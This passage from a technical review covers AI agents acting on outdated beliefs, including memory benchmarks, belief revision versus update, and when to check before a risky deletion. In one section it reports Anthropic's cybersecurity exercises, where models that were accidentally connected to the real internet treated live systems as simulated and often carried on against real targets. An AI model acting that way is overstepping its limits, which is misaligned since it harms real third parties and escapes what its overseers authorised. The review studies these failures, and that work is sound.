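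Telling the models that the environment might change and that they should be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. A longer prompt with example rules helped o3 and o4-mini substantially, but few of the others. Training worked better than prompting. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned open models of up to 8 billion parameters on some of the scenarios, using a method that rewards the preferred of two responses, and the models' scores on the remaining scenarios rose steeply. Even small models can evidently learn to account for elapsed time, so the low scores were probably due to earlier training not teaching it.

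The scores measure how closely the models match people's habits, and nobody checked whether the old result had really changed. But Cheng and colleagues had discarded the 46 per cent of versions on which people were unsure, so the models failed on cases that were clear to people. All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, tested newer models on scheduled changes, where the agent doesn't have to estimate a rate. In one conversation, a user books a medical check-up for 6 May and the assistant notes that they should fast beforehand. The user returns a month later and asks how to plan the evening. The record hasn't changed and doesn't show whether the user went to the check-up. Su and colleagues collected 940 responses from five models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and varied how the models learned the date.

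The models reliably called a clock tool when the prompt didn't include the date. Many then told the user to prepare for the check-up even though its date had passed, sometimes after noting this in their reasoning. Putting time information in the prompt reduced these errors, but they disappeared only when the prompt stated outright that the event's date had passed. Ordinary code can work that out. A program that stores a manager's approval could likewise tell the agent "this approval expired two days ago" instead of leaving it to compare two dates.

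Models that got this right often made a different mistake by assuming that the event had taken place. An agent told of a snapshot scheduled for 02:00 could likewise assume at 09:00 that the snapshot exists, with no evidence except that the scheduled time has passed.

### Changes that nobody mentions

An agent often learns of a change only through news about something else. Suppose someone posts in the team's channel that the payments group started using the test environment on Monday. The post doesn't mention the test volume, but it undermines the agent's belief that the volume is expendable. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls this an implicit conflict, in which a new observation invalidates an old belief without negating or correcting it.

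A stored belief about a user can go out of date in two ways. A later observation can concern the same attribute, as when a user who lives in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. A change in one attribute can also make a belief about another out of date. If a user who cycles to work mentions a broken leg, the assistant should stop planning bicycle commutes.

The STALE benchmark has 400 such scenarios, half of each kind. The two observations appear in separate sessions of a chat history, among unrelated sessions. The history can be up to 150,000 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text). Each scenario has three questions, for a total of 1,200. One is a direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work. Another is a request that assumes the old fact, such as one for a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. The last is an ordinary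 request, such as one for a commute plan. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of correct answers for same-attribute conflicts, then for conflicts that spread.

| System | Direct question | False assumption | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
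| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

The questions with a false assumption matter most for an agent that takes instructions. For example, "Delete the unused volume" assumes that the volume is unused. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best plain model, usually accepted false assumptions like this, even though it could spot most of the outdated facts when asked directly.

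Some of the benchmark's expected answers are debatable. In one scenario, the user has got used to life in Portland and later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by dry heat. The expected answer is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday, so a careful agent would ask. Still, debatable answers can't explain why the same model does much worse when a question contains a false assumption.

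Chao and colleagues also examined LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems they tested. For the direct questions and those with a false assumption, it retrieved the new evidence 78 per cent of the time. Even when it had that evidence, it failed 56 per cent of the direct questions and 99 per cent of those with a false assumption. Part of the problem arose earlier, when LightMem stored the new session. The corresponding old memory was among its top three matches in about 60 per cent of cases, but LightMem marked only 3 per cent of those old memories as needing an update. It therefore kept both the old and new versions, and had to resolve the conflict again for each later question.

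CUPMEM, a prototype remedy, checks for stale memories when new information arrives. A language model extracts the changes a session implies and collects old memories they might affect, including ones about related parts of the user's life. It then keeps each old memory, marks it stale, replaces it or marks the current value as unknown. Later answers can rely only on memories that are still active, and the system rejects a question's assumption if it has marked the underlying fact stale.

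With GPT-4o-mini, this raised the overall score from 8.7 to 68.0 per cent. Most of the gain came from direct questions and false assumptions. On ordinary requests CUPMEM scored well below plain Gemini 3.1 Pro, so even correctly updated beliefs often failed to affect the plan. CUPMEM also depends on a fixed list of personal-life categories, and someone would have to write another list for a cloud account.

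### Having the fact but using the old value

Fan and colleagues separated failures to keep track of facts from failures to retrieve them. They used a version of LongMemEval, a benchmark about long chat histories, that puts every fact needed for an answer into the prompt, so retrieval couldn't fail. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 36 of 306 questions wrong. Judge models from two families agreed that 16 of the 36 were state drift, a failure to keep track of a fact the model already had. Most of the rest were badly formatted answers or other errors.

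Those 16 cases are 44 per cent of the failures but only about 5 per cent of the questions. The labels are also uncertain, because judges agreed only fairly weakly in one comparison and human annotators found less drift than the models did. Fan and colleagues treat their rates as upper limits.

Fan and colleagues then built StateMemBench, which makes drift easier to identify. Each of its 322 questions has a known correct answer and a known trap answer, which a particular kind of careless reading would give. For example, a user may revise a number without restating a total that depends on it. Unlike in STALE, these links are explicit in the conversations, so the model doesn't have to infer them. With the whole conversation in its prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 15 per cent of the questions correctly and gave the trap answer to 64 per cent. These rates don't estimate how often drift occurs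 in ordinary use, because they come from scenarios selected to make careless reading fail.

StateMem, Fan and colleagues' own memory system, records each fact as a separate item, marks replaced items as superseded and hides them from the model. It raised DeepSeek's accuracy to 36 per cent and cut trap answers to 49 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours StateMem because, as the researchers acknowledge, its design mirrors the traps.

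A simpler method may be more useful in practice. Before answering, the model lists every value relevant to the question, with its revisions in order and the turn in which each appeared. On a sample of 60 questions, adding this step to existing memory systems raised accuracy by 32 to 67 percentage points. A control prompt asking for general notes of the same length also raised accuracy, and the ordered list accounted for 15 to 32 points of the total gain.

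*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) provides similar evidence from tool-using agents. The memories the agent retrieved included the latest value in 55 episodes, and the agent acted on that value in 30 of those.

The evidence for following links between facts is weaker. StateMem flags anything that depends on a changed value, much as Nilsson and Fikes stored derived facts with their supports. DeepSeek was slightly more accurate without the flags, at 37 per cent, because the flags also marked correct values as doubtful. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, passed changes along similar links, an idea they trace to the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s. Without this step, wrong answers rose from 3 to 11 out of 300, a difference that could be due to chance. Human annotators had supplied the links, which an agent would have to work out for itself.

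PACMI is right to keep superseded memories for questions about the past instead of deleting them. A reading that the volume was unattached at 15:00 yesterday is still true of that time, whatever has happened since, and an agent reconstructing the night's events would need it.

### When an outdated map is worse than none

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Memory Lies*, measured how much a stale memory harms the performance of an agent that can see the current state of its environment. Their agent crosses a frozen lake, a grid of 64 cells, and dies if it steps into a hole. It has a written memory of every cell, such as "safe" for solid ice. Some cells change before the agent sets out, making about nine of the 64 entries false. At every step, the agent sees the whole current grid as text.

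Each figure in the table is the percentage of 250 runs that ended in death. In the last column, the model first compared the memory with the current grid and removed the entries it judged false.

| Model | Outdated map | No memory | Filtered map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74 | 28 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 30 | 31 |
| GLM-5.1 | 22 | 2 | 10 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12 | 8 | 10 |

With the outdated map, GPT-4o's fatal runs lasted 8.5 steps on average, while its successful runs took 14.5. It walked straight into holes that the map marked as safe. The effect was much smaller for Qwen3.6-Plus. In another condition, where cells changed during the run, GLM-5.1 died slightly less often with the outdated map than without memory.

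Because the agent can see the entire grid, its memory adds no information, and the experiment can show only the harm memory does. A real agent keeps notes about things it can't currently see, so it would lose useful information by discarding them all. The result is a warning about giving a model old notes alongside a current reading of the same thing without indicating which is newer.

Better detection of false entries wouldn't have helped GPT-4o much. When Sun and Zhang removed exactly the false entries, GPT-4o did no better than with its own filter. Both GPT-4o and GLM-5.1 were much worse at finding false entries when they saw the grid as an image instead of text. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GLM-5.1 scored at least 0.88 from text but 0.07 from images. Qwen3.6-Plus did almost equally well with both. An agent that checks its notes against screenshots could therefore miss changes that it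 would have caught in a text listing.

### When the rules change

An agent may also remember how its environment responds, for example that a button opens the checkout page. In *GLOVE*, Yin and Du (2026) let agents build such memories, then changed the environment's rules without telling them. In a simulated online shop, GPT-4o with one common memory design succeeded in 85 per cent of rounds before the change and in none afterwards.

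GLOVE compares each outcome with the stored outcomes of the same action in the same situation. If new outcomes are repeatedly unlikely given those records, the agent repeats the action several times and replaces the records with the new results. In the shop, this raised success after the change to 90 per cent. GLOVE also helped when only the rewards had changed and every move looked the same as before. On a frozen lake with reversed rewards, the same memory design scored 50 after the change without GLOVE and 97.5 with it. Each of these figures comes from only 20 rounds.

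Updating from ordinary experience isn't always enough, because a stale belief can prevent the observation that would correct it. In one series with the open model Qwen3-30B, a first change put a hole below the agent, and a second made that cell safe again. An agent that kept only the latest outcome for each action adapted to the first change and succeeded in 16 of 20 rounds. After the second change, it never moved down in 381 actions, so it never discovered that the cell was safe and failed every round. With GLOVE, which deliberately tests suspect memories, the agent succeeded in 15 of 20.

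Repeating an action to see what happens is not an option when the action is a deletion. GLOVE has another mode that sets the contradicted memory aside and waits for evidence from normal work. On the frozen lake, this mode recovered from the two changes at rounds 32 and 54, compared with 26 and 45 for the mode that repeats actions. Both modes need a consequence that the agent can observe, and the consequence of a wrong deletion may not appear until the agent has finished its work.

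## Why agents keep a belief after contrary evidence

Some stale beliefs survive because the agent never makes the observation that would correct them. In other cases, the agent makes the observation but keeps the old belief. Always believing the latest observation would also be a mistake, because observations are occasionally false. When the observation is correct, what the agent should conclude depends on whether the world has changed or the agent was wrong all along.

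### Revision and update

*On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (Katsuno and Mendelzon, 1992) separates two ways of taking in a new fact. Belief revision handles new information about a world that has stayed the same, while belief update handles a change in the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* gives the example of someone who knows that either a book or a magazine is on a table, but not both. If a friend tells her that there is a book on the table, she should conclude that there is no magazine. If the friend tells her that somebody has since put a book there, she shouldn't, because the magazine may be lying next to it.

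Whether a deletion is safe can depend on the same distinction. Suppose an agent knows that exactly one of two volumes, v and w, holds customer data, but doesn't know which. It then looks at v and finds customer data.

| Possible before | If nothing has changed (revision) | If someone loaded customer data onto v this morning (update) |
|---|---|---|
| Only v holds customer data | Only v | Only v |
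| Only w holds customer data | Ruled out | Both |

Under revision, w holds no customer data and the agent can delete it. Under update, w may still hold some. If $B$ is the set of states the agent considers possible and $[p]$ is the set of states in which the new fact $p$ is true, revision gives

$$B * p = B \cap [p]$$

as long as the two sets overlap. If they don't, the agent moves to the states in $[p]$ that are closest to what it believed before. Update instead changes each old state separately and keeps all the results. (The POMDP's correction step is a revision with probabilities, and its prediction step is an update.)

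Katsuno and Mendelzon proposed attaching a time to each fact. If exactly one volume held customer data at 15:00 yesterday, and volume v held it then, volume w did not. But if the agent knows only that v holds the data at 09:00 today, w could still have held it yesterday. The timestamps in an agent's log can't show which case applies, because they record when the agent read something, not when it became true.

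An agent can also reject new information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes semi-revision, in which an agent weighs new information against the old beliefs it contradicts and may keep the old ones. One version protects a set of core beliefs by rejecting any input that conflicts with them. This could be sensible for an agent whose tools sometimes return cached copies, but if a core belief were false, the agent would reject any observation that contradicted it.

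### Tracking locks in a file system

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested whether agents update correctly when they have all the evidence they need. The test file system has three log files and a report, each locked or unlocked. The agent issues one command per turn, for up to eight turns. It has to move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked. The first observation lists every lock. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file and announces which file changed, but not whether it is now locked.

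The agent can always work out a file's lock value from the number of flips, $n$, since the log last stated it explicitly. The value is unchanged if $n$ is even and reversed if $n$ is odd.

Mouseli and Moayedi used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which can either reason in writing before each command or give the command directly. For the reasoning agents, they also varied how much of each earlier reply stayed in the prompt: all of it, everything except the reasoning, or only the command. The prompt always contained every observation and command. The violation rate is the share of attempts to move or delete files in the log folder that targeted a locked file.

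Qwen3-8B's violation rate was 22.8 per cent without reasoning and between 1.4 and 2.3 per cent with it, depending on what the prompt retained. Qwen3.5-9B's rate was 15.2 per cent without reasoning and between 3.4 and 4.8 per cent with it. Removing all the old reasoning from the prompt made little difference as long as the agent reasoned again each turn. The old reasoning mattered more in sixteen-turn episodes, where keeping all of it lowered Qwen3-8B's rate from 4.6 to 1.7 per cent.

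Most of the violations without reasoning did not involve stale beliefs. Of Qwen3-8B's 112 violations on log files, 106 involved a file that was last explicitly set to "locked" and that the job had not flipped since. In separate tests, the model nearly always answered correctly whether such a file was locked, so it evidently had this information but did not connect it to the rule about locked files.

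To isolate stale beliefs, Mouseli and Moayedi ran a second experiment at moments when the agent had earlier written a correct note such as "beta.log is unlocked". They generated the next command twice, once with nothing changed and once after an announcement that the job had flipped that file's lock. In 75 cases for each model, the flip locked the file, so the note became false and moving the file was a violation.

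| Qwen3-8B after the flip | Unsafe moves, out of 75 |
|---|---|
| No reasoning, earlier notes removed | 10 |
| No reasoning, earlier notes kept | 31 |
| Fresh reasoning, earlier notes kept | 21 |

Keeping the notes tripled the unsafe moves of an agent that didn't reason. But when a note correctly recorded a file as locked and the file stayed locked, keeping the notes cut unsafe moves from 19 to 3. Notes therefore have the same strengths and weaknesses as the persistence default. Qwen3.5-9B made 17 unsafe moves with its notes when it didn't reason, but with reasoning it often checked the file instead of acting.

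Fresh reasoning helped, but the model still made 21 unsafe moves out of 75. In all 21, the job had also flipped the same file earlier, and the model reasoned that the file was unlocked. It may have confused the new announcement with the old one. Labelling each announcement with its position in the sequence, such as "Event after command 4", cut the errors in a rerun from 26 to 13. The labels did little for Qwen3.5-9B or for agents that didn't reason.

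An agent has to redo this work every turn partly because the models seem able to keep a conclusion only in the text. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10 without revealing it, then asked in separate trials whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. If a model had picked a number, its probabilities of answering "yes" across the ten questions should add up to 1. For 11 of the models the total was less than 0.05, because they answered "no" to almost everything. One version of GPT-4o came close to 1, but its total fell to 0.08 when the range was 1 to 20, so it hadn't picked a number either. These models date from 2024 and 2025.

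### Reasoning from a different history

A model's written reasoning could merely comment on a decision it has already made. To test this, Mouseli and Moayedi built pairs of histories that were identical except that one file was locked in the first and unlocked in the second. They had the model reason about each history, then swapped the reasoning between the two.

When Qwen3-8B used its own reasoning, it moved the unlocked file in 45 of 114 pairs and never moved the locked one. When it was given reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, even though the history in the same prompt recorded the lock. Switching the history but keeping the reasoning changed the decision in at most two pairs. The result was similar in 122 pairs where the job had flipped the file once, with moves of the locked file rising from 4 to 39 when the reasoning was swapped. Qwen3.5-9B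 also followed the swapped reasoning in the simple pairs, but rarely after a flip.

An agent that reasons its way to a wrong conclusion will therefore probably act on it, even when the contrary evidence is a few lines above. Correcting the facts inside the reasoning may not be enough to prevent this. When Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the reasoning's statements about the lock, the decision changed in only one pair. The action seems to depend on the plan the reasoning reaches.

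Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots of the same length didn't help. Replacing it with an accurate table of every lock's state, placed just before the command, reduced Qwen3-8B's violations from 49 to 32 per cent of attempts on a set of saved prompts, while the model's own reasoning reduced them to 6 per cent. Neither extra text nor the correct state fully replaced working out what the state implied for the next command.

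### Belief inertia

In ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents do chores through text, an agent may see a knife on the table and then reason that it still has to find one. *Seeing Isn't Believing* examines 100 such cases, in which the agent's reasoning ignored what it had just observed. The agents were small models trained either by imitating good runs or by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful runs.

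To measure a belief, the researchers interrupt the agent with a yes/no question, such as whether the key is in the box, and compare the scores the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next word. If $\ell$ is the score, $h$ the history and $q$ the question, the belief is

$$\beta(h,q) = \big[\ell_{yes}(h,q) - \ell_{no}(h,q)\big] - \big[\ell_{yes}(\varnothing,q) - \ell_{no}(\varnothing,q)\big].$$

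The second bracket is the same difference measured without the history, which removes any general leaning towards one answer. The researchers flip the sign when the true answer is "no", so a positive number always indicates a correct belief.

Before the agent acted, its belief was close to zero. After it acted, but before it saw the result, the belief was strongly wrong. The observation then moved the belief slightly in the right direction, but it stayed wrong. That is unsurprising, because the researchers had selected cases in which the agent ignored the observation. The wrong belief before the observation is more informative, because it suggests that the model had filled in the result of its action before it got any evidence.

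The researchers next added a description of the true state to the prompt. The agents' beliefs became correct and they succeeded much more often, so the researchers conclude that failure to update was the main obstacle. Mouseli and Moayedi's table of locks helped much less, but the two results are compatible. An agent that needs a knife and knows where one is has an obvious next step, whereas knowing that a file is locked prevents a mistake only if the agent also applies the rule about locks. The added description also repeats what the agent had just seen, so some of the gain may come from seeing the same information twice.

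The study's remedy, Estimate-Verify-Update, makes the model write three things in order before each action: what it expected its last action to do, whether the observation matches, and a new summary of the situation. That summary replaces the full history in the next prompt. The table gives success rates on unfamiliar tasks in three simulated environments, without and with the method.

| Model | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
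|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, ReAct prompt | 47.6 → 49.8 | 12.8 → 13.6 | 57.8 → 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained by imitation | 50.7 → 56.7 | 20.0 → 34.4 | 13.7 → 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, also trained by reinforcement learning | 70.8 → 79.1 | 24.8 → 36.0 | 52.8 → 70.8 |

DeepSeek, the strong model, gained 1 to 3 points, and the small model gained 6 to 32. Model size may not explain the difference, because the small model learned the method in training, while DeepSeek only received instructions in its prompt.

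To check whether the method works just by making the model think longer, the researchers had DeepSeek reflect several times before acting. That version used slightly more reasoning text and solved 46.3 per cent of the ALFWorld tasks, against 49.8 per cent with Estimate-Verify-Update. This is some evidence that the content of the reasoning matters, but it comes from one model on one benchmark, and the repeated reflection did worse than the plain ReAct prompt. It is also unclear how much the "estimate" contributes as a prediction, because in the study's formulas the model already has the new observation when it writes down what it expected.

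### When the tool output is false

An agent that readily updates its beliefs will also accept false observations. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* starts from successful runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. It removes one tool output that the answer depended on, or replaces it with an irrelevant or false one, and then lets the agent continue with working tools.

The agents still reached the correct answer in 87.5 per cent of 3,175 altered runs with three models. In 54.8 per cent of runs, they did so without acknowledging that the earlier output was wrong. The agents often noticed missing or obviously irrelevant evidence, but usually missed well-written false evidence. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94 to 98 per cent of runs, depending on the condition, and Llama 3.3 70B in 71 to 78 per cent.

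In some of these silent recoveries, the correct answer may come from the model's training data rather than from belief revision, since HotpotQA's questions are based on Wikipedia. Training data can't supply a recent fact such as who attached a storage volume last night. Silent recovery also leaves the false statement in the log with nothing to mark it as wrong. If the agent writes a summary later, or another agent takes over, the statement can cause a mistake that the first agent avoided.

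### When a rule changes without notice

The announcements in the lock task tell the agent that something has changed. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) has no such announcements. Its agents handle a series of cases in settings such as health care and cybersecurity. Each case is a list of readings, and the agent picks one of four responses, ranked from weakest to strongest. A hidden rule determines the best response from a few of the readings. The agent can invent test cases and see how each response would score. Partway through, the rule swaps one relevant reading for another and reverses the effect of a third, so that a high value that called for a strong response now calls for a weak one. After each batch of real cases, the agent sees only its scores, although its own tests stay in the prompt.

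Wang and colleagues tested eight models, including recent ones from OpenAI and Google, but not either company's strongest. In the table, random choice would score 0 and a perfect score is 100. The middle column measures how well the model's description of the rule captured what had changed.

| Model | Score | Changes identified (out of 100) | Earlier tests repeated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
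| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3 | 63.7 | 10.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 47.6 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9 | 44.5 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 25.9 | 5.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

The six models that did clearly better than chance lost 27 points on average in the first batch after the change. Some loss was unavoidable, since an agent could not detect the change until its scores fell or it ran another test. But in the last two batches, all six were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier levels.

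In 36 per cent of the episodes that allowed the comparison, the model gave exactly the same description of the rule before and after the change. For GPT-6 Luna the figure was 66 per cent. That model repeated fewer than one earlier test on average, so it may have had little evidence of the change except worse scores, and part of its failure was not checking. But when Wang and colleagues required extra tests, the average number of different tests rose from 34 to 54 and the average score fell by 2 points. They suspect that the models chose uninformative tests.

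Old evidence can also hinder an agent. In another version, keeping completed cases in the prompt raised most models' scores but lowered Qwen3.8-27B's, possibly because it relied on cases that the change had made obsolete. An agent that pools cases from before and after the change treats an update as a revision, and may find no rule that fits them all. The models also noticed more often that a different reading now mattered than that a familiar one had reversed its effect. They fully identified the swap but missed the reversal in 18 per cent of episodes, while the opposite happened in 4 per cent.

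### A false premise in the instructions

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of cybersecurity exercises in which its models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. The assessment includes several tests of how the models interpreted the evidence.

Anthropic took the tool outputs from a run of Claude Mythos 5 and showed them to separate copies of the model, one at a time and without the rest of the log. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the outputs probably came from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly treated incoming evidence as real about 1 per cent of the time. It attributed most of the rest to a simulation and otherwise didn't raise the question of whether the evidence was real.

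That comparison exaggerates the difference, because Anthropic asked the copies directly whether each output was real, while the original model was busy with its task. The comparison is fairer for a second, unreleased model, because it covers a period when that model was trying to work out whether the outputs were real. Its copies judged 66 per cent of the evidence to be real, while the model itself judged 31 per cent to be real in its reasoning.

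The copies also lacked the instructions, and a model that has good reason to expect a simulation should need more convincing. A calculation gives an idea of how much more. Suppose the instructions make the model 99 per cent sure of a simulation, and each reading is three times as likely to come from a real system. After one reading, the odds of a simulation fall from 99 to 1 to 33 to 1, so the model should still be 97 per cent sure. After ten independent readings the odds are

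$$\frac{99}{3^{10}} = \frac{99}{59{,}049} \approx \frac{1}{596},$$

and it should be almost certain that the system is real. A strong expectation can therefore justify discounting a few signs, but not a long series of them.

If a model decides that the simulation copies everything, each observation is equally likely whether the environment is real or simulated, so no evidence can change the odds. Both models reasoned somewhat like this. When Claude Mythos 5 encountered real internet domains, it wrote that this was "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment", and the second model concluded that it was inside a full replica of the internet.

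Changing what Claude Mythos 5 stated didn't reliably change what it did. When Anthropic added signs at one decision point that the system was real, the share of responses that mentioned this possibility rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share that went ahead stayed at about 45 per cent. In every replay, one explicit line identifying the system as a live machine on the public internet stopped the model from continuing by the same route, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

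The model's recent activity seemed to have its own effect on what it did next. A reminder of which systems the task covered stopped the model 90 per cent of the time when the reminder came last in the prompt, but only 40 per cent of the time when three of the model's own turns came after it.

Anthropic at first attributed the incidents to the models' belief that they were in a simulation. It now thinks what the models wrote is too little to support that claim, and says its tools for reading their internal activity found only weak hints of unstated doubts. If an agent would carry out a plan whether or not it believed the system was real, correcting that belief won't stop the plan.

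### What keeps the old belief in place

Too little computation at the moment of action is a good explanation for the agent's errors in the lock task. The agent has to count flips, and fresh reasoning made its actions follow the flips more closely. But too little computation doesn't explain the error of Anthropic's second model, which spent about 50,000 tokens on whether the internet was real and reached the wrong answer. When Anthropic replayed that stretch, the model reached the same answer 75 per cent of the time. Longer reasoning gives a model more opportunities to find its mistake, but also to justify the conclusion it started with.

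Strong expectations could explain the errors of the ALFWorld agents, whose false beliefs formed before the evidence arrived, and of Anthropic's models, which read the same outputs differently in context. But *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models also have trouble keeping correct beliefs. In one of its two tasks, a model sees groups of three numbers, each marked as fitting or breaking a hidden rule, and lists all the rules that are still possible. Sometimes a message corrects an earlier mark, so the list should change. At other times the new evidence is redundant, so the list should stay the same. Qwen3.5-9B failed 60 per cent of the tests that required a change and 47 per cent of those that didn't, with a test counted as failed if any of three attempts went wrong. Failures of both kinds look more like trouble keeping track of the possible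 rules than a tendency to hold on to old beliefs.

Trust in instructions clearly played a part in the cybersecurity exercises, but similar instructions didn't lead every model to the same belief. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated. The instructions may have given the models a general idea that everything within reach belonged to the exercise, with each model filling in the details differently. Still, trusting instructions is usually right. For example, a user who says that an account contains only test volumes probably knows more about it than the agent can learn from a label.

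There is only indirect evidence that training on static tasks causes this failure. Instructing Qwen3.5-9B to track its evidence carefully made it slightly worse on both kinds of test. Rewarding it during training for listing the right rules cut its failure rate from 60 to 8 per cent on one and from 47 to 6 per cent on the other. Training it only on the other task, finding faults in circuits, cut the rates to 34 and 31 per cent, so the skill partly carries over. Xu and colleagues report an average reduction of 71 per cent across both tasks and both of the models they trained.

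Ordinary training evidently leaves this skill underdeveloped, but static tasks may not be the cause. The hidden rule and the faulty circuit in Xu and colleagues' tasks never change either, yet the models learned revision from them. Whether they would also get better at update is an open question. Anthropic found no single cause in its own training. Its newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, showed much less biased reasoning in simulated tests, and more alignment training reduced it further. Researchers could test the role of static tasks directly by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, with the environment changing partway through for only one copy.

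An engineer can often narrow down the explanation for a failure by replaying the log with one change at a time. One example is the agent that read the label "production" and still planned to delete the volume. If it stops when it has to reason before issuing the command, it probably did too little computation the first time. If it reads the listing correctly on its own but not at the end of yesterday's log, the earlier text is biasing it. Removing the user's remark that the account holds only test volumes would show how much the agent was relying on it. If the agent writes that the volume is in production and deletes it anyway, its belief is correct and the fault is in how it chooses actions.

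## Deciding when to check again before acting

If an agent's only readings of the volume are from yesterday, it can take new ones before deleting the volume. Such a read-only check of a belief against the environment is a verification. A plan can depend on dozens of beliefs, too many to check before every step, so the agent has to decide which to check and when.

### What a check is worth

In 1966 the decision analyst Ronald Howard calculated the value of a piece of information as the expected improvement from deciding with it instead of without it. If every possible answer would lead to the same decision, the information has no value, however uncertain the decision-maker is. For example, an agent that will keep the volume because the manager has withdrawn approval gains nothing by checking whether a machine is using it.

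A tempting shortcut is to ask how much a check would lower the risk of the planned action. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, show that the answer is always zero. Suppose a wrong deletion costs 20, and there is a 0.1 chance that someone has taken the volume in the day since the last reading. The expected loss from deleting it is 2. With the 95 per cent reliable status check from the POMDP example, a "free" reading (probability 0.86) leaves a 0.0058 chance that the volume is taken, and a "taken" reading (probability 0.14) raises it to 0.679. If the agent deletes the volume whatever the reading, its expected loss is

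$$0.86 \times 0.0058 \times 20 + 0.14 \times 0.679 \times 20 \approx 0.1 + 1.9 = 2,$$

the same as before. In general, for an action $a$ with loss $L(a,s)$ in state $s$,

$$\sum_o \Pr(o) \sum_s b(s \mid o)\, L(a,s) = \sum_s b(s)\, L(a,s),$$

because averaging the updated probabilities over all possible readings gives back the original ones. After subtracting the cost of the check, the score is negative, so a planner that checks only when the score is positive never checks anything.

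The check reduces expected loss when the agent can change its decision based on the reading. Suppose leaving the volume alone has a loss of 1, because the company pays to store it for another month. Without a check, that is the better option. With a check, the agent deletes the volume if the reading is "free" and leaves it alone otherwise, for an expected loss of $0.1 + 0.14 \times 1 = 0.24$. The check is therefore worth 0.76, minus the cost of running it.

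The check is worth that much only just before the deletion. If the agent waits a day after a "free" reading, the chance that the volume is taken rises back to about 0.105, and the expected loss from deleting it rises to 2.1. The agent would then leave the volume alone whatever the check had shown, so the check was worthless. Grum (1977) studied this loss of value over time in *Information Perishing and Replenishment*. In one of Howard's examples, a bidder who learns its own costs exactly can expect 1/96 of a unit more profit. Grum points out that this holds only if the information arrives in time to affect the bid and is still correct when the bidder uses it.

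A decision-maker who knows when a decision will come can time the check to suit it. Grum shows that refreshing the information at regular intervals can be the best policy under certain conditions when the timing is uncertain, as it is for an agent that may have to restart a server at any moment. The agent in the volume example chooses when to delete, so it doesn't need to check on a schedule.

### Delete, check or abstain

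Wang and colleagues prove that as mistakes become more harmful, the best choice can shift from acting immediately to checking first, and then to abstaining without checking. An agent that abstains does not act, and either leaves the state as it is or hands the decision to a person.

In the volume example, let $\theta$ be the cost of a wrong deletion. The chance that the volume is taken is still 0.1, the check is 95 per cent reliable and costs 0.05, and abstaining costs 1. The expected losses are:

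| Choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Delete now | $0.1\,\theta$ |
| Check, then delete only if the reading is "free" | $0.05 + 0.14 \times 1 + 0.005\,\theta = 0.19 + 0.005\,\theta$ |
| Abstain | $1$ |

In the middle row, 0.14 is the probability of a "taken" reading, after which the agent abstains. The figure 0.005 is the probability that the volume is taken but the check reads "free" ($0.1 \times 0.05$). Checking is better than deleting at once when

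$$0.19 + 0.005\,\theta < 0.1\,\theta, \quad\text{that is, when } \theta > 2,$$

and better than abstaining when

$$0.19 + 0.005\,\theta < 1, \quad\text{that is, when } \theta < 162.$$

Suppose storing the volume for another month costs $10. If deleting it by mistake would cost less than $20, the agent should delete it without checking. If the mistake would cost between $20 and $1,620, the agent should check first, and if it would cost more, the agent should leave the volume alone.

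For a chance $p$ that the belief is false, a check with reliability $r$ and cost $c$, and an abstention cost $\kappa$, the two thresholds are

$$\theta_1 = \frac{c + (1-\pi)\kappa}{p\,r}, \qquad \theta_2 = \frac{\pi\kappa - c}{p\,(1-r)},$$

where $\pi = (1-p)r + p(1-r)$ is the probability that the check confirms the belief. These hold as long as the check is cheap enough to be worth running at some value of $\theta$. In the example, a check that cost more than 0.81 would never be worthwhile.

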